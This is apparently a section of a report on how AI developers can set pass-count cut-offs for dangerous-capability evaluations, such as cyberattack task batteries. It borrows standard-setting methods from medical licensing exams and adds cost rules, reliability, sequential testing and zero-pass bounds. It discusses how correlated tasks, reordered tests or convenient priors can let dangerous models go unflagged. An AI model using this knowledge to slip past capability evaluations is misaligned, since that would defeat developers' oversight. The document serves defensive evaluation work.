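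The result would depend heavily on the choice of experts. They worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same challenges. One group thought that a model capable of such difficult technical work would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that tidy, isolated puzzles reveal little about the messier work of writing functional malware. On the fourth challenge, the three experts who answered in the first group settled on 55% to 60%, and both of those in the second group settled on 33%. With a limit of 50%, only the first group would call a model that could solve this challenge dangerous. Only seven experts answered for every challenge, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

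The experts also asked whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or consistently, and whether the model got one attempt or several. Angoff raters would need to know this too, since the chance of getting credit for a task depends on how many attempts are allowed. Murray and colleagues concluded that more hacking challenges wouldn't resolve the disagreement. They recommended measuring real-world help more directly, for instance by comparing how people perform with and without a model.

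A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), modelled nine kinds of attack, breaking each into the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. Nine experts worked through one of these models, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they were least certain about the most capable AI models.

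The researchers also used a language model to simulate five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human experts' figure for the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. A developer that relied on the simulated panel might therefore tolerate a much more capable model. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

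Both studies describe a model by the hardest task it can solve and assume that it can solve all the easier ones, whereas a pass-count rule ignores which tasks the model solved. The two measures are equivalent only if models succeed and fail in order of difficulty, and models with uneven strengths do not. An Angoff panel could translate the risk experts' description into a pass count by treating their dangerous model as the borderline model and estimating its chance of solving each task in the battery. But if the risk experts had picked the wrong level of danger, every Angoff rater would start from the same wrong description, and the standard error across raters would not reflect the mistake.

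## A licensing exam that requires a minimum number of stations passed

Many doctors who trained abroad have to pass the PLAB test before they can practise in Britain. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors there, runs the test in two parts. The practical part, called PLAB 2 or more recently the Clinical and Professional Skills Assessment (CPSA), has a rule much like the pass-count rules in AI safety policies. The GMC's *What is the PLAB 2 exam?* describes 16 eight-minute scenarios, or stations, covering anything a doctor in the second year after graduation might meet at work. In most stations an actor plays the patient while an examiner watches.

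The examiner marks each station out of 12, with up to four marks each for gathering information, managing the case and dealing with the patient. The examiner also grades the whole performance, from unsatisfactory to good. The grade does not count towards the candidate's result, but the GMC uses the grades to work out each station's pass mark by borderline regression. According to the GMC's *Understanding your results*, a candidate must both reach a required total score and pass a minimum number of stations to pass the exam.

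A few exams rely on the count alone. *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students* describes a Michigan State University exam that students pass by meeting the standard in at least four of six cases. The GMC's *Thematic report on the Clinical and Professional Skills Assessment formative meetings*, based on talks with 37 exam providers in 2019, mentions a method in which examiners pass or fail the candidate at each station instead of giving marks, and the provider counts the passes. Most of the 37 providers used a minimum number of stations passed as an extra requirement, but they had rarely modelled its effect on their results.

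### Compensatory and conjunctive scoring

Suppose every station in a 16-station exam has a pass mark of 6, so the pass mark for the whole exam is 96. A candidate who scores 12 in six stations and 5 in the other ten gets 122 and passes, despite failing ten stations. Exam writers call this compensatory scoring, because strength in one part offsets weakness in another. Under conjunctive scoring, a candidate must meet each requirement separately, so this candidate would fail if the exam also required passing at least ten stations.

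The usual argument for the extra hurdle is that patients need a doctor who is competent in all areas. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, cite a 1996 study in which expert judges strongly opposed full compensation in high-stakes clinical exams. They also suggest that exam designers add the hurdle because they don't entirely trust their own exams. Designers plan which skills the stations will cover before anyone has written them, and often don't check the finished stations against the plan. Mark schemes can also reward a candidate who performs the right steps unconvincingly. A minimum number of stations passed is meant to guard against these problems, though Homer and Russell leave open how well it does so.

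They expect a minimum number of stations passed to matter most when an exam covers very different skills. If the skills are closely related, candidates with a good total will have passed most stations anyway. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, nine of the 13 trainee surgeons passed whether or not they also had to pass half the stations.

The main argument against conjunctive scoring is that one unreliable component can make the overall pass/fail decision unreliable. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) examines a German medical course in which students had to pass two written papers and a practical exam separately. Each part had a reliability above 0.75, but the estimated agreement between students' overall results and their true standing was only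 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because only seven of the 147 students failed any part, so a few wrong decisions had a large effect on the estimate.

Students could also retake each part twice, and Möltner and colleagues estimated that about half of those below the standard would eventually pass if they learned nothing between attempts. A developer could create the same problem by retesting a flagged model and accepting the first score under the cut-off. For the dangerous model with a 0.6 success rate, the 10-of-20 rule misses it 12.8% of the time. If the developer could test the model up to three times on fresh, independent batteries, the rule would miss it 34% of the time.

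A pass-count rule is itself compensatory, since a pass on any task makes up for a failure on any other. Developers who want to limit this, because a model might be dangerous in one skill and poor in the rest, should flag a model that clears either of two hurdles. A licensing exam requires candidates to clear both, which protects patients by making a licence harder to get. If a model had to clear both before being flagged, more of the dangerous models would go unflagged.

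The earlier battery of 15 exploit tasks and 5 stealth tasks shows how much this matters. As before, the exploit writer and the stealthy model each pass a task with probability 0.9 if it tests their strong skill and 0.3 if it tests the other. The safe model passes each task with probability 0.4.

| Rule for flagging a model | Misses the exploit writer | Misses the stealthy model | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
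| At least 12 of 20 tasks | 1.5% | 90.5% | 5.7% |
| At least 12 of 20 and 4 of the 5 stealth tasks | 96.9% | 90.6% | 2.0% |
| At least 12 of 20 or 4 of the 5 stealth tasks | 1.5% | 8.0% | 12.3% |

The "or" rule catches most of the stealthy models but raises about twice as many false alarms. The "and" rule is nearly useless. Anthropic's cyber rule for Claude 3, which included expert review, also had this form.

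### How reliable a count of stations is

Matt Homer, who studies medical exams at the University of Leeds, tested whether the number of stations passed is stable enough to base decisions on. In *Setting defensible minimum-stations-passed standards in OSCE-type assessments* (2023), Homer analysed 442 PLAB 2 exams taken by about 18,500 candidates between November 2016 and March 2020. The exam then had 18 stations, and candidates had to pass at least 11. Homer estimated how much of the variation in station results came from each source.

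| Source of variation | Marks in a station | Passing or failing a station |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Examiner | 16.0% | 10.9% |
| Station | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| Everything else | 66.6% | 72.4% |

"Everything else" includes how well a particular candidate copes with a particular station. One station therefore reveals little about a candidate, and the choice of examiner affects the result about as much as the candidate's general ability does. This luck averages out over many stations. If we leave out differences between examiners and between stations, assuming they affect everyone in the same sitting equally, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability over 18 stations of 0.76 for the total score and 0.73 for the number of stations passed. Homer concluded that the count is nearly as reliable as the score.

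That conclusion is probably too favourable to the count. Homer's figures for passing and failing apply to an underlying log-odds scale, on which the statistical model fixes the "everything else" term, and not to the number of stations passed. Swanson (2018), in *Report of Analyses of PLAB Part 2 to the General Medical Council*, measured the count's reliability directly for 2,746 candidates and found it was 0.64, compared with 0.77 for the total score. Converting Homer's figures to plain passes and failures also gives roughly 0.6, so the two results seem to differ mostly because of the scale.

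Swanson estimated that the exam would need about 34 stations for the number of stations passed to be as reliable as the total score is with 18. Near the minimum, a candidate's count had a standard error of about two stations, so someone who passed 11 could plausibly have passed anywhere from 7 to 15 on another day. Swanson considered the count too unreliable for a high-stakes decision by itself, but good enough as a secondary hurdle.

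AI developers who use a pass-count rule often rely mainly on the count. When tasks allow partial credit, such as for completing some steps of an attack, these developers may be discarding as much information as the exam would. Nobody has shown that partial credit on agent tasks is as informative as an examiner's marks, but developers could check this with their existing results.

PLAB 2 has another advantage over most AI batteries: each station has its own examiner, so an unusually strict examiner can make a candidate fail at most one station. If a single examiner marked each candidate at every station, and different candidates had different examiners, the reliability of the total score would fall from 0.70 (counting differences between examiners and stations as error) to 0.37, by Homer's figures. A developer has a similar problem when it uses one AI grader for the whole battery and compares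 the score with a cut-off set using another grader.

### Four ways to set the minimum

A panel of mostly senior clinicians had chosen the 11-of-18 minimum, and it stayed the same whether a day's stations were easy or hard. Homer compared four ways to calculate a minimum from each exam's own results.

The simplest way to set the minimum is to require the same percentage of stations as of marks. If the pass mark for the exam is 55%, candidates must pass 55% of the 18 stations, which is 9.9, or 10 after rounding. But a candidate who earns 55% of the marks won't necessarily pass 55% of the stations. If the typical station had a pass mark of 45%, someone who scored 55% in every station would pass most of them.

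Another option is to set the minimum at the typical number of stations passed by candidates whose totals are close to the pass mark. This requires deciding how close a total must be. Two of the 442 exams had no candidates within one standard error of measurement of the pass mark, and 12 had none within half that distance.

Homer also tried a station-by-station method. It fits a logistic regression (a curve relating examiners' grades to the chance of passing) for each station to estimate how likely a candidate graded "borderline" is to pass, then adds up these probabilities to get the minimum number of stations a candidate must pass. This is Angoff's method with probabilities estimated from data instead of experts' guesses. The regression gave no usable answer for about 9% of stations, because either every candidate passed or the grades separated passes from failures perfectly.

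The method Homer preferred uses every candidate and always produces a number:

1. Plot each candidate as a point, with the total score *x* along the bottom and the number of stations passed *y* up the side.
2. Fit the straight line that comes closest to the points, $y=a+bx$.
3. Find the height of the line at the exam's pass mark *c*. This gives the minimum, $k=a+bc$, before rounding.

In one exam with 35 candidates, the line crossed the pass mark at 9.7 stations, so candidates had to pass at least 10 of the 18. Nine candidates failed on their total score, and two more failed only because they passed too few stations.

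The minimum number of stations depends on the exam's difficulty because it is calculated from the pass mark. When the stations are easier, candidates whom examiners grade as borderline earn more marks, so the pass mark rises and the line gives a higher minimum. In more recent exams, the average line had a slope of 1.85 and an intercept of −37.9, with both scores in percentages. A pass mark of 50% then gives 54.8% of the stations, or 8.8 out of 16, and a pass mark of 51% gives 9.1.

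Like the Angoff sum, *k* is only the average result for a borderline candidate, so an AI developer would have to set its cut-off below *k*.

### What happened when the GMC changed the rule

Across the 372 exams in Homer's 2023 study with all 18 stations, the regression gave minimums from 10 to 13. It matched the clinician panel's minimum of 11 in 68% of those exams, so 11 was a reasonable average, but a fixed number was too strict on some days and too lenient on others. *Assessing a dynamic method of setting the conjunctive standard* (Hankins, Homer and Caballero, 2024) described most fixed minimums as arbitrary and tried the regression on three months of PLAB results. The GMC adopted the regression in January 2024, when the exam had 16 stations and the fixed minimum was 10.

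*A review of the dynamic setting of the stations-to-pass requirement* (Homer, 2026) covers the next 549 exams, which 32,234 candidates took. Among exams with all 16 stations, the minimum was 9 stations in 51.3%, 10 in 48.1% and 11 in 0.6%. Homer also applied the old rule to the same results, so differences between groups of candidates cannot explain the differences in the table.

| Outcome | Fixed minimum | Minimum set by regression |
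|---|---|---|
| Passed | 59.0% | 63.7% |
| Failed only on number of stations | 10.6% | 5.9% |
| Failed only on total score | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Failed on both | 27.3% | 24.8% |

The new rule changed the overall result for 1,529 candidates, or 4.7%. Of these, 1,522 passed who would have failed under the old rule, and seven failed who would have passed. Homer took the results as evidence that the method works as intended and makes the exam's decisions more defensible. However, Homer devised the method and in 2023 declared a paid consulting role with the exam's panel.

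The review shows that the rule is workable and that its effects were close to what the GMC had predicted, but it offers less evidence that the decisions are more accurate. Nearly all the changes went in one direction, so the main effect was to make the exam easier to pass, which the GMC could also have done by fixing the minimum at 9. Someone would have to follow the 1,522 extra doctors into practice to find out whether they were competent. In 2018 Swanson had the opposite concern, because the pass rate had risen from about 68% to 80% after an earlier reform for no clear reason, and suggested, among other things, requiring more stations.

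Some of the movement between 9 and 10 is probably also chance. Before the GMC rounded up, the minimum for a 16-station exam averaged 9.02, so a tiny difference could decide whether it became 9 or 10. The unrounded minimums had a standard deviation of 0.34 stations. Even if every exam were equally hard, the height of the line would have a standard error of nearly 0.2 stations, given a typical 62 candidates per exam and counts as spread out as those in Swanson's data.

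### Adjusting an AI cut-off for task difficulty

The argument for adjusting *k* to task difficulty is stronger for AI, because developers replace tasks that have become too easy. Suppose the borderline model passes each of 20 independent tasks with probability 0.6, and the developer swaps ten of them for harder ones that it passes with probability 0.3. Its average falls from 12 passes to 9. If the cut-off stays at 10, the miss rate rises from 12.8% to 59.5%. Lowering the cut-off by three, to match the fall in the average, reduces the miss rate to 11.8%.

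If the cut-off can change, a developer could choose a convenient number after seeing the score. The GMC calculates its minimum after the exam, but with a formula it has already chosen. A developer could likewise publish its formula and the task estimates it uses in advance, and change the cut-off only when the tasks change.

The regression itself is much harder to borrow. Suppose 12 models have taken a 20-task battery, and their pass counts typically lie 1.5 tasks from the fitted line. At the models' average score, the 95% interval for the line's height is about one task either way. If the borderline model is two standard deviations stronger than the average, the interval widens to 2.2 tasks either way, so the same data could support a cut-off of 8 or 12. With so few points, including the model under test in the regression would noticeably shift its cut-off.

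The regression would need a pass mark on a separate total score as well as more models. PLAB 2 gets that mark from examiners who have seen many borderline doctors, and AI testers have no equivalent. The station-by-station method is easier to adapt, because developers can replace the measured chances with expert estimates and try these out on whatever models are available. The estimates would be subject to the same errors of judgement that Angoff panels make, but they would at least refer to the tasks in the battery.

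Cope and Cullen (2025) write in *PLAB External Examiner Report 2025* that the GMC withdraws a station if its pass rate is unusually high over repeated uses, because candidates may have learned its contents in advance. It would be dangerous for AI developers to copy this practice. AI models can also have seen a task during training, but a sudden rise in passes on a hacking task may mean that models have become better at hacking, which the battery is supposed to detect. A developer should read the transcripts before dropping such a task, and count the passes unless it finds a leak.

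## Setting the cut-off by the cost of each error

Angoff ratings and borderline regression estimate what a borderline candidate would score. The harm done by each kind of error determines how far from that score to put the cut-off. Zieky and Perie give the example of a licensing test for airline pilots, where passing someone who should fail is clearly worse than failing someone who should pass. For most school tests, they write, people's values differ on which error is worse, and no evidence can show who is right. They add that if one of the errors does no harm, nobody needs a cut-off. If false alarms did no harm, for example, a developer could apply safeguards to every model.

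### The cost rule

Suppose that after testing, a developer puts the probability that a model is dangerous at *π*. Releasing the model without extra protections has an expected cost of *π* times the cost of a miss, $C_{miss}$. Flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *π* times the cost of a false alarm, $C_{fa}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$\pi>\frac{C_{fa}}{C_{fa}+C_{miss}}$$

If missing a dangerous capability is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag a model whenever the probability that it has the capability is above 1/21, or about 5%. This means flagging many models that are probably safe.

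Only the ratio of the costs matters. For example, needless protections might cost $50 million, and missing a dangerous model might carry a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected cost of a miss is then $1 billion, 20 times the cost of needless protections.

A score does not determine *π* by itself. The developer also needs a prior probability, $\pi_0$, which is how likely the model was to be dangerous before anyone tested it. General benchmarks and the results of earlier models might suggest a value. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the score *x*:

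$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the 20-task example, dangerous models pass each task with probability 0.6 and safe ones with probability 0.4. If the tasks are independent, each pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. With a prior of 10%, a model that passes 9 tasks has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous, which is just under the line. A model that passes 10 has a 10% chance, so the cut-off is 10.

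If the tasks have a residual correlation of 1/6, the beta-binomial model gives a likelihood ratio of (*x* + 2)/(22 − *x*). A perfect score multiplies the odds by only 11, compared with about 3,300 for independent tasks. The table shows the cut-offs when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Prior probability of danger | Cut-off, independent tasks | Cut-off, *r* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 18 |
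| 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 30% | 8 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 (flag every model) |

When tasks are correlated, the score is weaker evidence, so the prior matters more. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 50%, a model that fails every task still has an 8% chance of being dangerous, so no score could justify releasing it without safeguards.

Using the wrong cut-off can be worse than not testing. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, protecting every model without a test gives an average loss equivalent to 0.90 false alarms per model. If the tasks are correlated, the 10-of-20 rule gives a loss of 0.92 because it misses so many dangerous models. A cut-off of 6 gives a loss of 0.79.

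### If nobody knows the costs

A developer that picks a cut-off implicitly takes a position on how bad a catastrophe would be and how likely a new model is to be dangerous, even if nobody can say what either figure is. With independent tasks and a 10% prior that the model is dangerous, a cut-off of 10 makes sense only if a miss is between 9 and 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A cut-off of 12 implies a ratio between about 2 and 4. A developer that chose 12 would have to defend the view, which few people would accept, that releasing a dangerous model is at most four times as bad as protecting a safe one needlessly.

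Rough estimates of the ratio may also be good enough. With independent tasks, raising the ratio from 20 to 1,000 lowers the cut-off only from 10 to 5. This argument is weaker when tasks are correlated, because any ratio above 99 would then mean flagging every model.

The prior is harder to defend than the costs. A company eager to release a model could persuade itself to use a prior of 1%, which would raise the cut-off from 6 to 18 when tasks are correlated. It would be safer to have someone outside the company set a range of priors before the test, and to use the lowest resulting cut-off.

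### How exams estimate wrong decisions

Exam boards report two figures for how often their decisions are right. Classification accuracy is the share of candidates whose result matches their true status. Classification consistency is the share who would get the same result on two equivalent forms of the test. A board can't observe anyone's true status and rarely gives candidates the exam twice, so it estimates both figures from a single sitting.

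Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, proposed a way to do this that, according to Lathrop, often appears in exams' technical reports. It starts from the test's reliability, *R*, and works out an effective test length, which is the number of separate right-or-wrong questions that would produce scores this reliable:

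$$\tilde n=\frac{(\mu-X_{min})(X_{max}-\mu)-R\sigma^2}{\sigma^2(1-R)}$$

Here *μ* and *σ*² are the mean and variance of the scores, and $X_{min}$ and $X_{max}$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. The method then fits a flexible beta curve to the distribution of true scores. For each true score, it uses a binomial distribution with the effective length to predict the candidate's score on another form. It assumes results on the two forms are independent once the true score is fixed. When Livingston and Lewis checked the method, its estimates were within one percentage point of the actual values in most cases.

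That check does not detect when tasks share something other than the target capability. Suppose half the models tested are dangerous, with an average success rate of 0.6, and half are safe, with an average of 0.4. Within each group, the tasks have a residual correlation of 1/6. The scores then have a mean of 10 and a variance of 24, and the usual formula gives a reliability of 0.83. The effective length is 20, so the check shows no problem.

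| 10-of-20 rule | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks, actual | 81% | 70% |
| *r* = 1/6, Livingston-Lewis estimate | 87% | 83% |
| *r* = 1/6, actual | 67% | 56% |

Correlation between tasks lowers the actual figures but raises the method's estimates of them. The method counts a model as truly above the line if it would pass at least half of an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind. A model that is good with the battery's command-line tool meets that standard whether or not it can hack. The method's second form is also a battery with the same tool. The 56% is the agreement between two batteries built with different tools, and Zieky and Perie note that flipping a coin would achieve 50%.

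In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) examined two reading tests of four testlets each and found that the traditional reliability figures were substantial overestimates. Livingston and Lewis's method takes reliability as an input, so an overestimate also inflates its estimates of accuracy and consistency. Calculating reliability by treating each task family's total as a single score corrects for luck within families, but not for luck that affects the whole battery.

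*Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, a note on a family of exam models, argues that all real data have some dependence, and that it usually just spreads the measures out a little without changing their order. That may be reassuring for a long exam that ranks candidates, but it is less so for a 20-task battery with a cut-off, because spreading the measures away from the cut-off makes the decisions look more certain than they are.

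The same issue led to a dispute about the exam for British family doctors, in which an examiner scores the trainee on three areas in each of 12 simulated consultations. Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics tell GMC* reports that in November 2025 a group of assessment experts complained that the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had calculated reliability as if the exam produced 36 independent scores instead of 12. An RCGP (2024) article had put the exam's reliability "far in excess of 0.8". The critics argued that the inflated figure made the standard error too small and the pass mark two or three marks too low, so more than 150 trainees who should have failed passed each year. The college replied that its method differed from that of some other exams but was robust, and the General Medical Council (GMC) said it was looking into the matter.

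### Which way the margin goes

The standard error affected the pass mark because many boards add a safety margin based on it. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between an observed score and the score expected over many equivalent tests:

$$\text{SEM}=\sigma\sqrt{1-R}$$

The GMC sets the pass mark for the practical part of the PLAB test by adding one standard error to the sum of the stations' cut scores. An independent group that reviewed the exam for the GMC supported this margin for patient safety. It accepted that the margin might seem unfair to borderline candidates, but said that removing it would undoubtedly let through some who should fail. The GMC added no margin to the written part, whose reliability was at least 0.9, compared with about 0.65 for the practical part.

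The GMC is cautious in other ways besides rounding up the required number of stations. Homer reports that it sets each station's cut score slightly above the borderline grade (at 1.2 on a scale where borderline is 1) and calculates the required number of stations from a total pass mark that already includes the standard error.

All of these adjustments protect patients by making the exam harder to pass. An AI developer has to adjust in the opposite direction, subtracting the margin from the borderline model's expected score and rounding down, because a lower cut-off protects the public by making models easier to flag.

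Copying the exam's convention unchanged would be a serious mistake. The borderline model described earlier passes 12 of 20 tasks on average. The standard error of its pass count is 2.2 if the tasks are independent and 4.5 if the correlation between tasks is 1/6.

| How the developer sets the cut-off | Cut-off | Misses, independent | Misses, *r* = 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2.2 and round up, as an exam would | 15 | 87.4% | 67.2% |
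| No margin | 12 | 40.4% | 43.7% |
| Subtract 2.2 and round down | 9 | 5.7% | 23.3% |
| Subtract 4.5 and round down | 7 | 0.6% | 13.0% |

A developer that ignored correlation would probably set a cut-off of 9. In the mixed group of dangerous and safe models above, the reliability of 0.83 gives a standard error of 2.0, less than half the true figure. Swanson's report for the GMC recommended estimating the exam's standard error by generalizability analysis, which separates the variation due to candidates, examiners and stations. AI testers would need results from batteries with different tools to do a similar analysis.

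Subtracting exactly one standard error is only a convention. If scores follow a bell curve, the miss rate for the borderline model is about 16% before rounding. When a miss would be very harmful, the cost rule may call for a larger margin. With the correlated tasks, keeping the miss rate under 5% requires a cut-off of 4, which would flag 82% of safe models. The developer would then do better to improve the battery.

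The standard error covers chance, but a developer needs some margin for other reasons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that testers can't run evaluations constantly, yet must make sure that a model doesn't reach a threshold unnoticed. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that a system is safe, adds that better tools may make a model more capable after its release, so it calls for a large margin before accepting that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. If testers expect such changes to raise a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6, they should already worry about a model that now averages 10 passes. Subtracting one standard error from 10 and rounding down gives a cut-off of 7, even for independent tasks.

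### Two cut-offs with an undecided zone

With a single cut-off of 10 passes, a developer would treat models with 9 and 10 passes differently even though the test doesn't clearly separate them. The developer could instead clear models below a lower cut-off, apply full protections above an upper one, and test further in between. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues allows this, since the result that would rule a capability in can differ from the one that would rule it out.

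Suppose the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%, and the developer wants to clear a model only if that probability is at most 1% after testing, and treat it as dangerous only if it is above 50%. With 20 independent tasks, the developer would clear models with 7 passes or fewer and treat those with 13 or more as dangerous. Among both dangerous and safe models, about 56% of each group would fall in between. With a correlation of 1/6, the developer would clear only models that passed no tasks and treat as dangerous only those that passed all 20, so nearly every model would be undecided.

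A weak test should have a wide undecided zone, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the models in it. If it releases them without protections while testing continues, the upper cut-off determines which models are protected, and with independent tasks 58% of dangerous models go out without the protections they need. If it protects them in the meantime, it wrongly clears only 2% of dangerous models, but 58% of safe models are temporarily protected too. Protection is the better choice because releasing a dangerous model without it does more harm than temporarily protecting a safe one, and further testing can correct a false alarm. STREAM also asks developers to report how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment. A company that allows only two days will find it hard to treat "undecided" as a real outcome.

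Some test batteries can support only one of the two cut-offs. The blog Planned Obsolescence observes that easy biology tests have a "weird one-directionality", because failing them suggests that a model is safe, but passing them doesn't show whether it is dangerous. A model that scores high on such a battery should therefore be given harder tests.

### Stopping a test early

Testers can shrink the undecided zone by giving more tasks to the models in it, and save effort by stopping early when the result is clear. The NCLEX, the US licensing exam for nurses, works this way. After every answer, a computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question of suitable difficulty. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains that the exam normally ends when the computer is 95% certain that the candidate is above or below the passing standard.

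If a candidate reaches the maximum number of questions without a clear result, the computer drops the 95% requirement and uses its final estimate. A candidate who runs out of time before answering the minimum number of questions fails automatically. An AI developer could keep the 95% rule but would have to change the ending rules, so that a model is flagged if the test has not cleared it by the last task or is cut short.

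The sequential probability ratio test is a simpler version for a battery of similar tasks. Testers update the likelihood ratio after each task and stop when it crosses an upper or lower limit. In the running example, where each pass multiplies the ratio by 1.5 and each failure divides it by 1.5, they only have to track the difference between passes and failures. Suppose they flag the model when passes lead by 8 and clear it when failures lead by 8. The chance of either error is

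$$\frac{1}{1+1.5^{8}}=3.8\%$$

The test takes 37 tasks on average. A fixed battery needs about 67 to keep both errors under 5%.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML workshop, 2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this approach to proving that a model lacks a capability. The testers choose a success rate that would be dangerous and ask whether the results are strong enough to conclude that the model's true rate is lower. The sequential version gives the same guarantees as a fixed test but needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

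Those guarantees depend on the trials being independent. If the tasks in the example have a correlation of 1/6, the sequential test clears about 32% of dangerous models instead of 3.8%. A fixed battery of 67 such tasks would do about as badly. Stopping early adds another problem if tasks from the same family come one after another, because a model could fail eight tasks in a row from just two families and be cleared before it reached the others. Testers can reduce this risk by taking one task from each family in turn and not allowing the test to stop until it has covered every family.

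Statisticians have developed sequential tests for clustered data. *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) reports false-positive rates between 4.7% and 6.9% in simulations with a 5% target, and far higher rates for repeated testing without a correction. Such methods need many clusters, but most dangerous-capability batteries have few.

Correlated tasks are a problem for Bayesian approaches too. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on language model evaluations, relies on the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends only on the data and the prior, not on the rule for stopping, so testers can look at the results as often as they like. But the calculation has to describe the data correctly, and one that treats correlated tasks as independent will reach high confidence too soon. The paper warns that choosing tasks adaptively, or testing a model that changes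 during the evaluation, may undermine the decision to stop.

Sequential tests are also harder for outsiders to check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point depends on the results so far, so it may vary between runs. A developer could reorder the tasks until one order cleared the model. Publishing the order and the limits beforehand would prevent this.

### What zero passes show

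The most favourable result a developer can get is a model that passes nothing, as when Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated attacks. If a model can solve a share *p* of such tasks and the tasks are independent, it fails all *n* of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 13 tasks the bound is about 21%. (The Wilson interval given earlier reached 23% because it is two-sided and approximate.) A model that completes more than 21% of such attacks would fail all 13 less than one time in twenty, so failing all 13 is good evidence that a model is less capable than that, but not that its success rate is below 10%.

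| Tasks, all failed | 95% upper bound on the share the model can solve |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

All these bounds assume independence. With a correlation of 1/6, the bound for 13 tasks rises to about 39%.

A developer that tests for several capabilities needs even more tasks, because each test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. One version of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's adjustment for this divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, a permitted error of 5% becomes 1% for each, and the number of failures needed to show that a success rate is below 10% rises from 29 to 44.

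A test that allows no passes can also easily fail to clear a safe model. A model that solves 1% of tasks has a 25% chance of passing at least one of 29. A test that allows one pass needs 46 tasks to give the same 10% bound, but it clears this model 92% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports that models lacked a capability had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

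The bound applies only to tasks like those in the battery, attempted with the same tools and effort. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capability, because someone else may get more out of the model than the testers did. The 21% is therefore a limit on what the model does under test conditions, and a developer needs separate evidence that its elicitation was good.

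To decide whether to clear the model, the developer has to consider the prior probability that it is dangerous and how bad each error would be. Suppose the prior is 30%, a safe model would never complete an attack, and a dangerous one would complete 20% of them. After 13 failures on independent tasks, the probability of danger is 2.3%, which is below the 5% cut-off, so the developer can clear the model. If a dangerous model would complete only 10% of attacks, the probability is 9.8%, and the developer should flag the model even though it failed every task. The developer should also flag it if the rate is 20% but the tasks have a correlation of 1/6, because the probability is then 9.2%.

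## A cut-off for a 24-task battery, worked from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model is dangerously good at lateral movement within a network. The developer builds a battery of 24 tasks in 8 families of 3, with a separate practice network for each family. The numbers below are invented, but the decisions follow the order in which a real developer would need to make them.

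### From the claim to the ratings

The developer first writes down the claim that a low score should support: the model cannot move through a medium-sized company's network without setting off standard security software. It then decides that the rule may miss at most 5% of borderline models and should flag at most 30% of safe ones. If these limits conflict, the limit on misses takes priority.

The developer next describes the borderline model as one that succeeds on half of all networks of this kind, given ordinary hacking tools, a fixed token budget and one attempt per network. Ten security experts use Angoff's method to estimate this model's chance of passing each task, and their average estimates add up to 12 passes, or 0.5 per task. For the safe model, the developer uses an earlier model that failed at realistic attacks even with expert help. It passes 20% of the tasks, or 4.8 on average.

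The developer also needs the residual correlation. Results from several models suggest it is about 0.4 between tasks in the same family. Tasks in different families may also be correlated, because all 24 run in one command-line tool. The developer therefore calculates the cut-off under three assumptions: no correlation, a correlation of 0.4 within families only, and a correlation of 0.4 within families and 0.1 between them.

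### Choosing the cut-off

With *n* tasks in families of *m*, a correlation $r_w$ within families and $r_b$ between them, the variance of the pass count is

$$\sigma^2=np(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)r_w+(n-m)r_b]$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The cut-off is the largest whole number that satisfies

$$k\le np+0.5-1.645\,\sigma$$

The 0.5 allows for the fact that scores are whole numbers, so "6 or fewer" covers everything below 6.5 on the curve.

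For independent tasks, the borderline model's variance is 24 × 0.25 = 6 and its standard deviation is 2.45. The limit is 12.5 − 4.03 = 8.47, so *k* is 8. The safe model's standard deviation is 1.96, and a score of 7.5 is 1.38 standard deviations above its average of 4.8, so about 8% of safe models score 8 or more.

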